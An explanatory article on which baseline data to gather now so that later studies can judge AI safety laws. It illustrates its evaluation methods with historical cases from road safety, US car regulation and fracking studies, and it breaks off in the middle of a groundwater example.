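# Which baseline data to collect now so that later studies can judge AI safety policies

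## What a baseline is and how later studies use it

A baseline is a record of how things stood before a policy could affect them. Researchers need one to find out years later whether a law did what its supporters hoped. They measure the same outcome again in the same way and compare the two results. A study done after a policy has taken effect to estimate what it changed is called a retrospective study.

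California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have safety laws on advanced AI that are new or about to take effect, so people can still collect baselines for them. Around 2030, people will want to know whether those laws reduced the harm that AI systems cause, and perhaps also how they affected AI capabilities, model behaviour, employment and the information people read. The answers will depend a good deal on what companies, statistical offices and researchers record now.

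Economists who assess a rule before it takes effect use the word "baseline" differently. For them, as in the Mercatus Center's *Baselines*, it means a forecast of the world without the rule, and explicitly not a snapshot of the present or recent past. Evaluators call this the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people, companies or systems without the policy. Researchers can't observe a counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, mainly from measurements taken before the policy. The Mercatus Center gives an example of a poor estimate. In 2010 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule on coal dust in mines and assumed that, without the rule, inspectors would keep issuing as many citations as they had the previous year. The department had one year's figure and no evidence about the trend.

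### Why a fall in harm proves little

In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that governments should treat reforms as experiments and keep the records that an experiment needs. Much of today's practice descends from this article. Its main example is an unusually severe crackdown on speeding in Connecticut, which Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 in a year, and Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives.

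Campbell considered what else could have produced the same drop of 40 deaths. The weather in 1956 might have been dry, or drivers might have bought seat belts. Deaths also varied from year to year anyway. The drop after the crackdown was the largest between 1951 and 1959, but only just, and two of the earlier rises were bigger. Ribicoff had also acted because 1955 was a terrible year. In any series that fluctuates, the value after the highest point so far will on average be lower, whether or not anyone has done anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Campbell thought it explained at least part of the fall. The same problem arises in judging any AI law that a legislature passes after an unusually bad year.

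If the danger on the roads had not changed and each death were independent of the others, chance alone would make two successive years with about 300 deaths each differ by 40 or more about one time in ten. Real deaths cluster, since one crash can kill a whole family and one icy week can affect a whole state, so the true chance is higher.

Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross eventually concluded that the crackdown did have some effect, for two reasons. Deaths did not rise in any year from 1956 to 1959, which was unusual for the series. And Connecticut's death rate per person had been rising towards the rates of four comparable states until 1955, but then fell faster than theirs. Both arguments rely on counts that officials in Connecticut and the other states had been keeping since well before anyone planned a crackdown.

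HM Treasury's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, updated in May 2026, ranks random assignment highest and before-and-after comparisons with no comparison group lowest, particularly those with only one measurement before the policy and one after. Legislatures almost never assign laws to companies at random, so later studies will usually have to use the methods in between, all of which depend on baseline data.

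### Difference-in-differences

The simplest way to improve on Ribicoff's arithmetic is to find a comparison group, meaning companies (or states, or people) that the law doesn't cover, or covers only later. Researchers take the change in the covered group and subtract the change in the comparison group over the same period:

$$\text{effect} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

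where $C$ is the average outcome at covered companies and $N$ the average at companies not covered.

Suppose that harms per million uses of an AI system go from 12 to 9 at covered companies, and from 10 to 9 at the others. The estimate is

$$(9 - 12) - (9 - 10) = -3 + 1 = -2.$$

The rate at the uncovered companies fell by 1 harm per million uses for some reason other than the law, perhaps better tools or more careful users. If the rate at the covered companies would also have fallen by 1 without the law, it would have reached 11. It fell to 9, so under that assumption the law prevented 2 harms per million uses.

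Without the earlier figures, both groups stand at 9 and the law seems to have had no effect. A researcher who has earlier figures only for the covered companies overestimates the effect, because they attribute the whole change of 3 to the law.

The method assumes that, without the law, the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel, which can mean by equal amounts or by equal percentages. In the example, the uncovered companies' rate fell by 1, or a tenth. If the covered companies' rate would also have fallen by a tenth, it would have reached 10.8, and the estimated effect is −1.8 instead of −2. The choice can matter much more. Suppose the covered companies' rate had gone from 40 to 35 while the others' went from 10 to 8. Assuming equal amounts, the effect is −5 + 2 = −3, so the law helped. Assuming equal percentages, the covered companies' rate would have fallen by a fifth to 32 without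 the law, so ending at 35 means the law did harm. Data from one period before the law and one after can't settle which assumption is right, but data from several earlier periods often can, because they show whether the groups' rates used to move by equal amounts or equal percentages.

The baseline needs data from several periods before the policy, for the companies it doesn't cover as well as those it does. It also needs an identifier for each company, so that a later researcher can sort the figures into the two groups and re-sort them if the legislature changes which companies are covered. An industry-wide total is nearly useless for this purpose. HM Treasury says an impact evaluation is less feasible when the data are coarse totals or when nobody sought the data until the policy was already established.

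Definitions also have to stay constant. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, recorded petty larceny rose sharply because he also reformed the record-keeping. Complaints that patrolmen used to leave out now went into the records. Recorded murders barely changed. A jump caused by a change in measurement is called a series break. Campbell observed that newly appointed reformers tend to cause series breaks, and he advised keeping a partly flawed measure comparable rather than losing comparability altogether. Where officials must change a definition, they can limit the loss through dual reporting, which means collecting figures under both the old and new definitions for a while so that researchers can link the two series.

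A baseline might give harms per million uses because a count of harms means little without exposure, the amount of use or opportunity for harm behind it. But estimates of exposure can also be wrong. Connecticut's mileage figures depended on an assumed number of miles per gallon. Slower cars burn less fuel per mile, so a successful crackdown would have lowered the estimate of miles driven and made deaths per mile look higher than they were. Campbell therefore preferred raw counts. AI use changes too fast for raw counts to be enough, but his example is a good reason to record harms and uses as two separate series, and not only their ratio.

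### Trends, mixtures and thresholds

Some laws cover everybody at once and leave no comparison group. An interrupted time series is the usual fallback. Researchers project the trend from before the law forward, and compare the projection with what then happened. In HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A*, a catalogue of evaluation methods, the recommended tool is an ordinary regression, which one can write as

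$$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d\,(t - T)\,D_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the outcome at time $t$, and $D_t$ is 0 before the law starts at time $T$ and 1 from then on. The slope before the law is $b$, the jump at the start is $c$, and the change in slope afterwards is $d$. If harm rates in the three years before a law were 14, 13 and 12, the projection for the next year is 11, and an observed 9 means a jump of −2. A researcher who has only the 12 can't calculate that projection.

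A real series needs many more points than the three that make a trend in a textbook, because researchers must separate the trend from seasonal swings. Each month's figure also tends to resemble the last, so twelve months carry less information than twelve independent measurements would. Researchers also need nothing else important to have happened at the same time as the law. That condition looks hard to meet in AI, where a new model's release could shift the rate of harm in the same quarter. Campbell warned that this design can detect only abrupt and decisive changes, since a gradual reform looks just like background drift. Many laws do phase in, so the record should also include the precise date each duty began.

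Synthetic control is a way to manufacture a comparison when no single uncovered unit resembles the covered one. Researchers build a weighted mix of uncovered units:

$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

$Y_{jt}$ is the outcome in uncovered unit $j$. Researchers choose the weights $w_j$ so that the weighted mix of uncovered units follows the covered unit as closely as possible in the years before the law, then keep those weights fixed. The estimated effect of the law is the gap between the covered unit and the mix after the law begins. HM Treasury illustrates the method with California's tobacco control programme. Alberto Abadie and colleagues weighted other states to reproduce California's cigarette sales per head from 1970 to 1988, then applied the same weights to later years. Sales fell faster in California than in this synthetic California.

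That study is believable because its baseline covered nineteen years. Suppose a covered company has a harm rate of 12, and three uncovered companies have rates of 14, 10 and 8. An equal mix of the first two averages 12, and so does a mix with two parts of the 14 and one part of the 8. With only one earlier measurement, both mixes match the covered company equally well, but they may diverge the next year. A mix can be trusted only if it has tracked the covered company through many rises and falls. All the uncovered companies in the pool must therefore have kept the same measure, with the same definition, for the same years.

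A comparison across a legal threshold looks at cases just above and just below it. If a rule applies to firms above a certain size, the firms close to the line on either side should be much alike except for the rule. Campbell and Donald Thistlethwaite introduced this method, regression discontinuity, in 1960 to study a scholarship, comparing students who had barely won it with students who had barely missed it. Many laws have such thresholds. California's SB 53, for example, applies above a certain amount of computing used in training. Kay and Migueis (2025) collect cases from banking in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, a note for the US Federal Reserve. One concerns the Durbin amendment, which capped the fees that larger US banks earn on debit card payments. Card income at the covered banks fell substantially relative to exempt banks. But the covered banks made up more than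 90 percent of the loss by charging more on deposit accounts, which a baseline of card fees alone would not have shown.

Some companies see a threshold coming and deliberately stay below it, so the baseline should include each firm's size, measured on the scale the law uses, from before the threshold existed. Later studies can then detect bunching just below it. The baseline should also include the outcome for firms on both sides. Campbell thought the main extra burden was keeping equally good records on those who miss the cutoff, and that administrators who did so prepared for later studies, "the budgets for which need not yet be in sight". Even with better records, a threshold study needs many cases near the threshold, and its findings hold for those cases. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so such a study may have few cases to compare, and its findings would apply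 least to the very largest.

### How early the baseline must begin

Companies may change what they do long before a rule binds them, in response to a draft bill, a speech, a consultation paper or nervous investors. Such a change is called an anticipation effect. Kay and Migueis expect it most where compliance is complex, slow and costly, which seems to describe testing and documenting an AI model.

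In the earlier example, the covered companies went from 12 to 9. They might have been at 13 before a draft of the law appeared, then tightened their practices and reached 12 by the time it took effect, while the other companies stayed at 10. A researcher whose baseline starts on the effective date still gets −2, but one whose baseline starts before the draft gets (9 − 13) − (9 − 10) = −3. If the covered companies had instead rushed to release risky products before the deadline, the later baseline would overstate the reduction.

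Kay and Migueis point out that firms in the comparison group may also adjust to a rule that applies only to others, because they expect it to cover them eventually. Both groups then improve, the difference between them shrinks, and an effective law appears weak. Careful statistical analysis afterward won't fully correct this, but it helps to have a baseline that starts before the first credible sign of the law and a dated record of such signs.

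### When the harm is rare

The harms that matter most to AI safety are uncommon, and counts of uncommon events are noisy, so a study needs enough events to detect a change such as a law halving the rate. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is called the study's statistical power.

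Assume equal exposure before and after. If the law did nothing, any given event is as likely to fall in the first period as in the second, so about 1/2 of all events should come before. If the law halved the rate, 2/3 should. The total number of events needed to tell 2/3 from 1/2 is

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} + 0.84\sqrt{\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac13}}{\tfrac23 - \tfrac12}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.980 + 0.396}{0.1667}\right)^2 \approx 68$$

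The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for a 5 percent significance level (two-sided) and 80 percent power. The study must include about 68 events, with two thirds of them (about 45) before the law and the other 23 after it.

That is for a halving, which would be a great success for most laws. For a fall of 12 percent, the size of Connecticut's, the same formula gives roughly 965 events before and 846 after, or about three years of Connecticut's road deaths on each side. A study needs still more events if it uses a comparison group, which adds its own noise, or if the events come in clusters. With too few events, a study can also suggest an effect that isn't there. If a country records 8 serious incidents before a law and 4 after, the recorded rate has halved, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 39 percent of the time. HM Treasury's *Magenta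 Book* (2026), the British government's central handbook on evaluation, also warns that small samples can hide a real effect or suggest a false one. It calls for more statistical power where missing an effect would have serious consequences, for instance where a policy makes irreversible changes. Unfortunately, those cases often have the fewest events, and nobody would want to wait for 45 instances of the worst harms that AI laws aim to prevent.

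Recording near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and other frequent precursors lets later studies detect a policy's effect sooner. Suppose a country has five serious incidents and 50 near misses a year, and a policy halves both rates. If a study needs 45 events from before the policy and 23 from after it to detect the change, counting serious incidents would take about nine years on each side of the policy, while counting near misses would take about one.

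Using precursors gives faster results, but it assumes that they move with the harm, so that a law that halves the near misses also roughly halves the incidents. This assumption can fail. A law that requires companies to report near misses will raise the count even if it reduces the harm. Companies may also work on the indicator instead of the problem, which Campbell expected wherever an indicator becomes a target. A law can also change what an indicator means. Campbell's example is the German divorce law of 1900. The divorce rate changed by a statistically significant amount after the law, but the change did not show whether marriages had become happier or even more stable. Researchers can guard against these problems to some extent if the baseline includes serious incidents as well as near misses, because they can then at least check whether the two rose and fell together before the law.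 Several different precursors are better than one, since a law is unlikely to distort them all in the same direction.

### What can wait and what cannot

A baseline that met all these demands for every outcome would be expensive, but some of the data can be collected later. Laws stay published, and an employer's payroll files for 2026 will probably still exist in 2030 for a researcher who has permission to use them. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How do you know if a regulation worked?* (2026) has a good example of what existing records can show. The committee scrutinises the reviews that British departments write of their own regulations, usually within five years, and complains that too many describe what happened but cannot explain why. As a counterexample, it gives Jan David Bakker and Nikhil Datta's study of a June 2019 law that stopped letting agents in England from charging tenants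 more than £50 in fees. They applied regression to existing lettings records to separate the law's effects from other influences on the market. They found that tenants saved £376, landlords lost £74 and agents lost £288, with no significant exit from the market by agents or landlords.

The committee concludes that such analysis rarely needs expensive new data collection. That may be right for rents, because each tenancy leaves a record of a contract and a payment. It is much less convincing for a chatbot's bad advice, which may leave no record outside the company's own logs. Even for rents, a reader named Maureen Treadwell objected in a comment on the post that the real shortage was of evaluations designed in advance. She feared that a static regression could confuse the ban's effects with those of the pandemic and the jump in interest rates after 2019.

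Other data are unrecoverable, meaning that nobody can gather them later if they weren't gathered at the time. Survey answers are the clearest example. A worker asked in 2030 how often she used AI at work in March 2026 can't give the answer she would have given that month. The behaviour of a withdrawn AI model is also unrecoverable unless the company has kept a model snapshot (a fixed version that people can run again). Without one, nobody can ask the model new questions, and its old test scores cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Some data are recoverable for a limited time, such as usage logs that a company deletes on a schedule.

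Current British guidance on this is sensible but was written with a different kind of policy in mind. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) advises evaluators to work out which baseline data they could still collect afterwards, adapt existing monitoring to capture the rest, and set priorities where collection is expensive. A footnote adds the rule about anticipation, that the baseline should be taken before the policy influences the outcomes. The guidance also notes a difficulty specific to AI: a system may make possible an activity that didn't exist before, which leaves it unclear what the baseline would measure. But its subject is the government's own use of AI, such as a chatbot that answers citizens' questions. The AI material added to HM Treasury's handbook in 2026 concerns evaluators who use AI in their work, according to its *Summary of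 Magenta Book Updates* (2026). Officials who have to judge a law that binds AI companies must therefore rely on the general advice. In it, HM Treasury warns that without early planning of data collection, an evaluation may be "impossible, severely limited, or unnecessarily expensive".

The Connecticut data also had a gap that no one could fill later. Campbell wanted direct evidence that drivers had slowed down, because a crackdown on speeding could hardly have saved lives in the intended way if speeds hadn't changed. A few hundred five-minute films of the highways each year, taken at random places and times, would have provided that evidence at moderate cost, but nobody made them. Campbell instead had to use speeding violations as a share of all traffic violations, which also depends on what police officers and judges choose to do.

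## Car safety rules in the United States: total deaths were known, but not the details of crashes

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 led to federal equipment standards for new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for every occupant, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a steering column that absorbs energy when the driver hits it among the required equipment. The federal government proposed the first standards in December 1966, finalized them in February 1967 and put them into effect on 1 January 1968. But its national census of fatal crashes has data only from 1975, seven years after the standards took effect and shortly before economists began arguing over whether the standards had saved any lives.

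### What the country had counted

The National Safety Council published the number of road deaths each year, split into car occupants, truck occupants, motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists, and a few other groups. Estimates of miles driven existed too. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives 28,183 deaths among people in cars and light trucks in 1960 over 662 billion miles, or about 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

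No national file recorded the details of individual crashes, such as the car's model year and equipment, where each person sat, whether they wore belts, and who died. A smaller file, Automotive Crash Injury Research, held some of these details for the 1950s and 1960s. In the crashes it covered, doors came open in 43 percent of those involving cars built before 1956, 23 percent for 1962–63 models and 12 percent for 1967–68 models. Carmakers had therefore been strengthening doors for a decade before a federal standard required it. A study that compared doors just before and just after 1968 would have missed most of the improvement.

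The census that began in 1975 is now called the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, or FARS. According to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*, an agency in each state reports every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. The records include the model year, the point of impact, and each victim's age, seat and belt use.

### Peltzman's projection

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" in 1975. He had to work from published totals, and his main method was a relative of the interrupted time series. He began by fitting a regression to the years before regulation, relating the death rate to economic conditions and other influences, among them young drivers. In outline,

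$$R_t = a + b_1X_{1t} + b_2X_{2t} + \dots + b_kX_{kt} + e_t$$

where $R_t$ is the death rate in year $t$, the $X$s are the influences and $e_t$ is whatever they fail to explain. He then put the later values of the $X$s into the fitted equation. The result was a forecast of the death rate without the rules, and the gap between the forecast and the actual rate was his estimate of what the rules had done.

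In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls asking a research assistant to calculate the effect of the safety rules, and the assistant "couldn't find any benefit". His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Engineering studies, however, had implied that deaths would be 20 percent higher without the required devices.

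Peltzman offered two reasons for the discrepancy. Buyers would have wanted some of this safety anyway, and drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risk. He thought of a driver as trading safety against "driving intensity", meaning speed and thrills. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, turns the second reason into a small model. Let $x$ be the risk of an accident and $s$ the safety of the car, and suppose a driver who accepts risk $x$ can enjoy intensity $sx$. The driver dislikes risk, likes intensity, and maximises

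$$U = (1-x)^c\,(sx)^d$$

where $c$ and $d$ measure how much each matters. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d/x = c/(1-x)$, and so

$$x = \frac{d}{c+d}.$$

The car's safety $s$ has dropped out, so if the car becomes twice as safe, the driver drives twice as intensively and faces the same risk as before. This result depends on the formula chosen for $U$. With other preferences, drivers offset only part of the safety gain, and LibreTexts acknowledges that theory can't determine how large that part is.

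The theory can be tested with pedestrian deaths. Safer cars protect their occupants but not pedestrians, so if drivers respond by driving more recklessly, more pedestrians should die. Peltzman found this pattern in the yearly national figures (fewer occupant deaths, more pedestrian deaths, more nonfatal accidents) but not when he compared states. The abstract of his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, also from 1975, describes the evidence as only "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

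### The replies, and what crash records would have settled

Some critics challenged Peltzman's regression. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. It also found that some of his variables were correlated with one another, and that his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, likewise found that reasonable changes to the model changed the results. This can happen with any projection from a short run of annual totals.

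The injury researcher Leon Robertson argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) that Peltzman's totals combined deaths that had little to do with one another. He revised the model to account for which deaths involved cars and which involved motorcycles, and removed proxies that he thought distorted the results. He then found that regulation had reduced deaths, but he found no effect on pedestrians.

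Later economists mostly thought the offset was smaller than Peltzman had claimed, though some agreed that it existed. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting.

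Crash records from before 1966 could have settled much of this. Pedestrian deaths are the clearest case. If new equipment made drivers reckless, the extra pedestrian deaths should have involved cars with that equipment, while older cars on the same streets killed no more pedestrians than before. Checking this requires the model year of the car that hit each pedestrian and some estimate of the miles driven by cars of each model year. The yearly totals included neither. Records of motorcyclist deaths would also need to show whether a car was involved and its model year, because a rider skidding off an empty road is not evidence of how car drivers behave. Records of each driver's age would also have shown whether young drivers had the effect they have in Peltzman's equation.

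Such records need to start before the rules. From 1975 on, researchers could compare 1965 and 1970 cars, but by then the 1965 cars were ten years old and perhaps had different kinds of owners. With earlier records, they could have compared cars of the same age, such as three-year-old cars in 1965 and in 1971.

Even a census of fatal crashes would not have shown whether nonfatal accidents increased, which was part of Peltzman's claim. No crash records could show how much safety equipment people would have bought without a law.

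### Comparing model years

NHTSA eventually worked around the missing baseline. Old cars stay on the road for years after a rule for new cars takes effect, so FARS, which began in 1975, still recorded deaths in cars built before the standards. Analysts could use the model year in each record to compare the last cars built without a safety device with the first cars that had it.

NHTSA's first comprehensive evaluation of a standard, from 1981, concerned the steering column. The old column was essentially a rigid pole that a frontal crash could push back towards the driver. The new one telescopes and absorbs the blow. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors fitted it to all their North American cars from the 1967 model year, and every 1968 car had it. Because only some 1967 cars had the new column, the analysts left that year out and compared 1966 models with 1968 models.

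FARS contains no crashes that everyone survived, so they couldn't calculate deaths per crash. They used front-seat logic instead. Passengers almost never hit the steering column, so passenger deaths could serve as the comparison group. Kahane gives the counts for frontal crashes from 1975 to 1979:

| Model year | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Drivers per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 (rigid column) | 2,119 | 1,048 | 2.022 |
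| 1968 (energy-absorbing column) | 2,573 | 1,463 | 1.759 |

More drivers died in the 1968 cars, but there is no sign in this that the column failed, because driver deaths were only 21 percent higher than in the 1966 cars, while passenger deaths were 40 percent higher. The reduction for drivers relative to passengers is

$$1 - \frac{1.759}{2.022} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 percent. A second comparison, with drivers who died in side and rear impacts, gave 11.1 percent, and NHTSA took the average, 12.1 percent. Even with nearly 10,000 deaths across the two comparisons, the 90 percent confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 15.5 percent.

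If people drove 1968 cars further, at night, or on worse roads, drivers and passengers would both die more often, and the ratio between their deaths would stay roughly the same. The method can therefore separate the column's effect from these differences. But reckless driving, such as speeding, also endangers both, so the method can show that the column protects a driver in a crash but can't detect the behaviour that Peltzman was worried about.

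For injuries, the analysts used a separate sample of crashes from 1977 to 1979 in which at least one vehicle needed towing. The sample included survivors, so they could calculate injury rates per occupant. Among front-seat occupants of 1961–65 cars, 38 of 4,958 had serious cuts to the face or head from the windshield, or 7.66 per thousand. In 1966–70 cars, which had the new windshield, 52 of 26,110 did, or 1.99 per thousand, which is 74 percent lower. The "before" rate comes from cars that were at least twelve years old when they crashed.

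### From single devices to 613,501 lives

By 2014 NHTSA had published 82 evaluations, and 31 technologies had shown a statistically significant reduction in deaths. Kahane combined them by working backwards from the people who did die. If $A$ people died in cars with several devices, and device $i$ cuts the risk of death by a fraction $e_i$, the number who would have died without any of the devices is

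$$P = \frac{A}{(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_k)}.$$

If 100 belted drivers of 2001 cars died in a certain type of frontal crash, 134 would have died without air bags, which reduce deaths in such crashes by 25.3 percent. Belts reduce them by 42 percent, so without belts as well, 231 would have died. Without the energy-absorbing column too, the number would have been 263. The three devices therefore saved an estimated 163 people. Kahane calls this "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify those 163. The calculation doesn't count anyone twice, because each device's percentage comes from cars that already had the devices introduced before it.

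Kahane applied the method to every death in FARS, extended it back to 1960, and estimated that 613,501 lives had been saved by 2012. Seat belts account for more than half. For the years before 1975, he had to estimate the missing data. FARS and the National Safety Council's counts overlapped from 1975 to 1980, which gave him a ratio for converting the older totals, much as dual reporting would have done. He then assumed that the mix of crash types and seating positions had been the same in the 1960s. Fewer than 3 percent of the lives saved fall in those years, so the assumption barely affects the total, but the estimate for the Act's first eight years depends on it completely.

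The total also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the devices. Kahane concedes that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits. The total also measures the effect of the technologies, which is not quite the same as the effect of the law. Kahane credits 547,938 of the lives saved to equipment that met a standard already in force, and the rest to voluntary improvements. Some carmakers would presumably have fitted some of the required equipment anyway, in which case some of those 547,938 lives would have been saved without the law. Others may have fitted it early because they saw the rules coming, in which case the law also accounts for some of the lives credited to voluntary improvements.

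Kahane estimates that the safety devices saved 2,178 people in cars and light trucks in 1972, while 40,103 died. Deaths would have been about 5 percent higher without the devices. That is far below the 20 percent that Peltzman took from the engineering studies, mainly because so many older cars were still on the road. Meanwhile, the baby boomers were passing through their most dangerous years as drivers and new interstate highways were opening, so a forecast of total deaths could easily miss by 5 percent for reasons unrelated to car design. Peltzman's finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence that drivers cancelled the benefit by driving less carefully, since he might well have found no effect even if they hadn't changed their driving.

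His opponents' totals also look unreliable. In *Automobile safety regulation*, Robertson (1984) used a regression to estimate that the rules had saved about 45,000 lives from 1975 to 1978, and wrote that several investigators had reached similar results by other methods. Kahane's figures for the same four years add up to about 14,000. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans complained that two much-cited studies of the same data, one of them by Robertson, had found "absurdly high benefits" in one case and no benefits in the other.

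Comparing model years worked well only when devices arrived at different times or protected different people, and when records showed which cars had them. Manufacturers strengthened door locks gradually from about 1962 to 1968, and NHTSA doesn't know exactly which models changed when, so its estimate that stronger locks reduced deaths in rollovers by 15 percent rests on a much looser comparison of trends. Another 24 standards for cars and light trucks had not been evaluated by 2014. For some of them, NHTSA doubted that the rule had changed much. For others, such as those on accelerator controls and flammable interiors, the obstacles included too few cases to analyse and data that didn't identify the modified vehicles or the relevant crashes.

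## Gas drilling and leaded petrol: a baseline missing from public records and one that existed by accident

NHTSA could make up for some of its missing crash records because cars built before the standards stayed on the road for years. Researchers studying groundwater near a gas well can't do the same, because once a company has drilled the well, nobody can sample the water as it was before.

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well at high enough pressure to crack the rock, so that oil or gas flows out. The technique dates from the late 1940s, but it spread rapidly after companies combined it with horizontal drilling around 2000. By 2011 companies were drilling and fracturing 25,000 to 30,000 new wells a year in the United States. Some people living near the wells complained about their water, and in 2010 Congress urged the Environmental Protection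 Agency (EPA) to find out whether fracking was to blame.

### What the EPA could not determine

The final assessment, *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), took six years and cost about $29 million. The EPA concluded that fracking and the activities around it can affect drinking water in some circumstances, such as large spills, leaking wells and unlined waste pits. It could not estimate how often this happened nationally or fully describe how severe the effects were, the two things a legislature would most want to know.

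The agency blamed several gaps in the data. No one had a complete record of where companies took water, fractured rock or disposed of waste. At more than 70 percent of the wells in an industry disclosure registry, operators kept at least one chemical confidential, so a scientist taking a baseline sample might not know what to test for. Local measurements of water quality from before and after fracking were also "not usually collected or readily available".

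In a 2015 draft, the EPA said it had found no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts". It dropped the sentence after comments from its outside science advisers because it had no numbers to support the claim. If hardly anyone tests the water before drilling, a short list of proven cases could mean that contamination is rare or that most cases can't be proven.

The EPA had meant to collect a baseline itself. Under the plan set out in *Update on EPA's Prospective Case Studies* (Briskin, 2013), scientists would drill monitoring wells at several depths at each site and sample the water every three months, for a year before fracking and a year afterwards. But they needed access to the companies' land, and the EPA had no power to insist on it. According to InsideClimate News' *Can Fracking Pollute Drinking Water?*, which draws on internal emails that Greenpeace obtained, almost every company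 refused. Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's largest gas producers, negotiated for more than two years. It refused to allow a monitoring well on its drilling pad in Louisiana, then began drilling there before agreeing on terms with the EPA, which had to start again elsewhere. Plans for a second site, in Oklahoma, also failed. The EPA describes these events more mildly, saying that it found no location that suited both the science and the "business needs" of its partners.

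Even if these studies had gone ahead, they wouldn't have shown how often water changed near wells across the country. They would have covered only a few sites, run by companies that had volunteered, and presumably wells where those companies expected no problems. But they could have shown whether and when the water changed at a particular place, and the EPA had almost no evidence of that kind.

### Why methane in a water well is ambiguous

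Much of the argument has been about methane, the main component of natural gas. Methane in tap water isn't toxic, but it can build up in a basement and explode. It occurs naturally in the groundwater of northeastern Pennsylvania, where drilling in the Marcellus Shale grew quickly after 2006. Microbes make some of it, and some has seeped up from deep rock over a very long time. In Wayne County, the US Geological Survey (USGS) found methane in some private water wells before any gas drilling there.

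Suppose a household's water contains 15 milligrams of methane per litre a year after a company drills for gas nearby. If it contained 15 before, drilling probably made no difference, but if it contained 1, a leaking gas well is an obvious possible cause. The later methane reading is the same in both cases. Laboratories can narrow the possibilities by measuring carbon isotopes, ethane and helium, which help to distinguish deep gas from microbial gas. These tests show where the gas formed, but not when it reached the water.

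Residents of Dimock, Pennsylvania, sued a gas company in 2009 over methane in their water wells. A USGS scientist told EARTH Magazine, in *Naturally occurring methane found in groundwater in New York*, that there hadn't been enough data from before drilling to say whether the gas was natural. To avoid the same problem in south-central New York, he and a colleague then sampled 66 household wells there, all at least 1.5 kilometres from any gas well.

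One earlier sample may not be enough, because methane levels can vary over time without any drilling. In Pike County, Pennsylvania, the USGS sampled four wells every month for a year because so little was known about this variation. Without such data, a researcher can't tell whether a rise from 3 to 6 milligrams came from a leak or from normal variation.

### The studies that disagreed

Stephen Osborn and colleagues at Duke University published the first prominent study in 2011. Holzman (2011), in *Methane Found in Well Water Near Fracking Sites*, reports that they sampled 68 private water wells in Pennsylvania and New York in 2010, about two years after fracking began in the area. Of the 60 wells in which they measured methane, the 26 within a kilometre of a gas well averaged 19.2 milligrams per litre, and the 34 further away averaged 1.1. They found no fracking fluid in the water, which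 suggested that if the gas wells were responsible, gas was leaking through faulty casings rather than rising through fractured rock.

Osborn's team had no samples from before drilling, so their comparison assumes that water near the gas wells once contained about as much methane as water further away. Companies don't choose drilling sites at random, so this may not be true, and with only 26 nearby water wells, a few with very high methane could account for much of the difference. *Increased stray gas abundance in a subset of drinking water wells* (Jackson, Vengosh and colleagues, 2013), a larger study by the same group, covered 141 water wells and detected methane in 82 percent of them. Concentrations were six times higher within a kilometre of a gas well. The isotopes and the ratios of helium to methane suggested that some of the gas came from deep rock. This strengthened the case that drilling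 had contaminated the water, but it didn't show whether the gas arrived before or after drilling began.

In 2015 Donald Siegel, a hydrologist at Syracuse University, and four co-authors reached the opposite conclusion using more than 11,000 water samples. Chesapeake's contractors had collected them between June 2009 and November 2011 from homes within three quarters of a mile of where the company planned to drill. According to InsideClimate News' *Fracking Study on Water Contamination Under Ethics Review*, 75 percent of the samples contained no detectable methane, and in the rest the amount was unrelated to distance from a gas well.

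Siegel's team did not use these baseline samples for a before-and-after comparison. Another gas well was often already operating nearby, so the team compared homes closer to existing wells with homes further away, much as Osborn had done. Nobody in the study went back to the same homes after Chesapeake had drilled, so there were no later measurements to compare with the thousands taken beforehand.

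The two results are less contradictory than they look. Li and colleagues (2016) point out that the Duke studies included wells around Dimock, where investigators have concluded that a few gas wells contaminated 18 water supplies. They suggest that Siegel's data could also have contained such cases, hidden among thousands of clean samples. A made-up example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose 2,000 homes are near a gas well, and leaks have added 20 milligrams per litre to the water of 10 of them. The average for the 2,000 homes rises by

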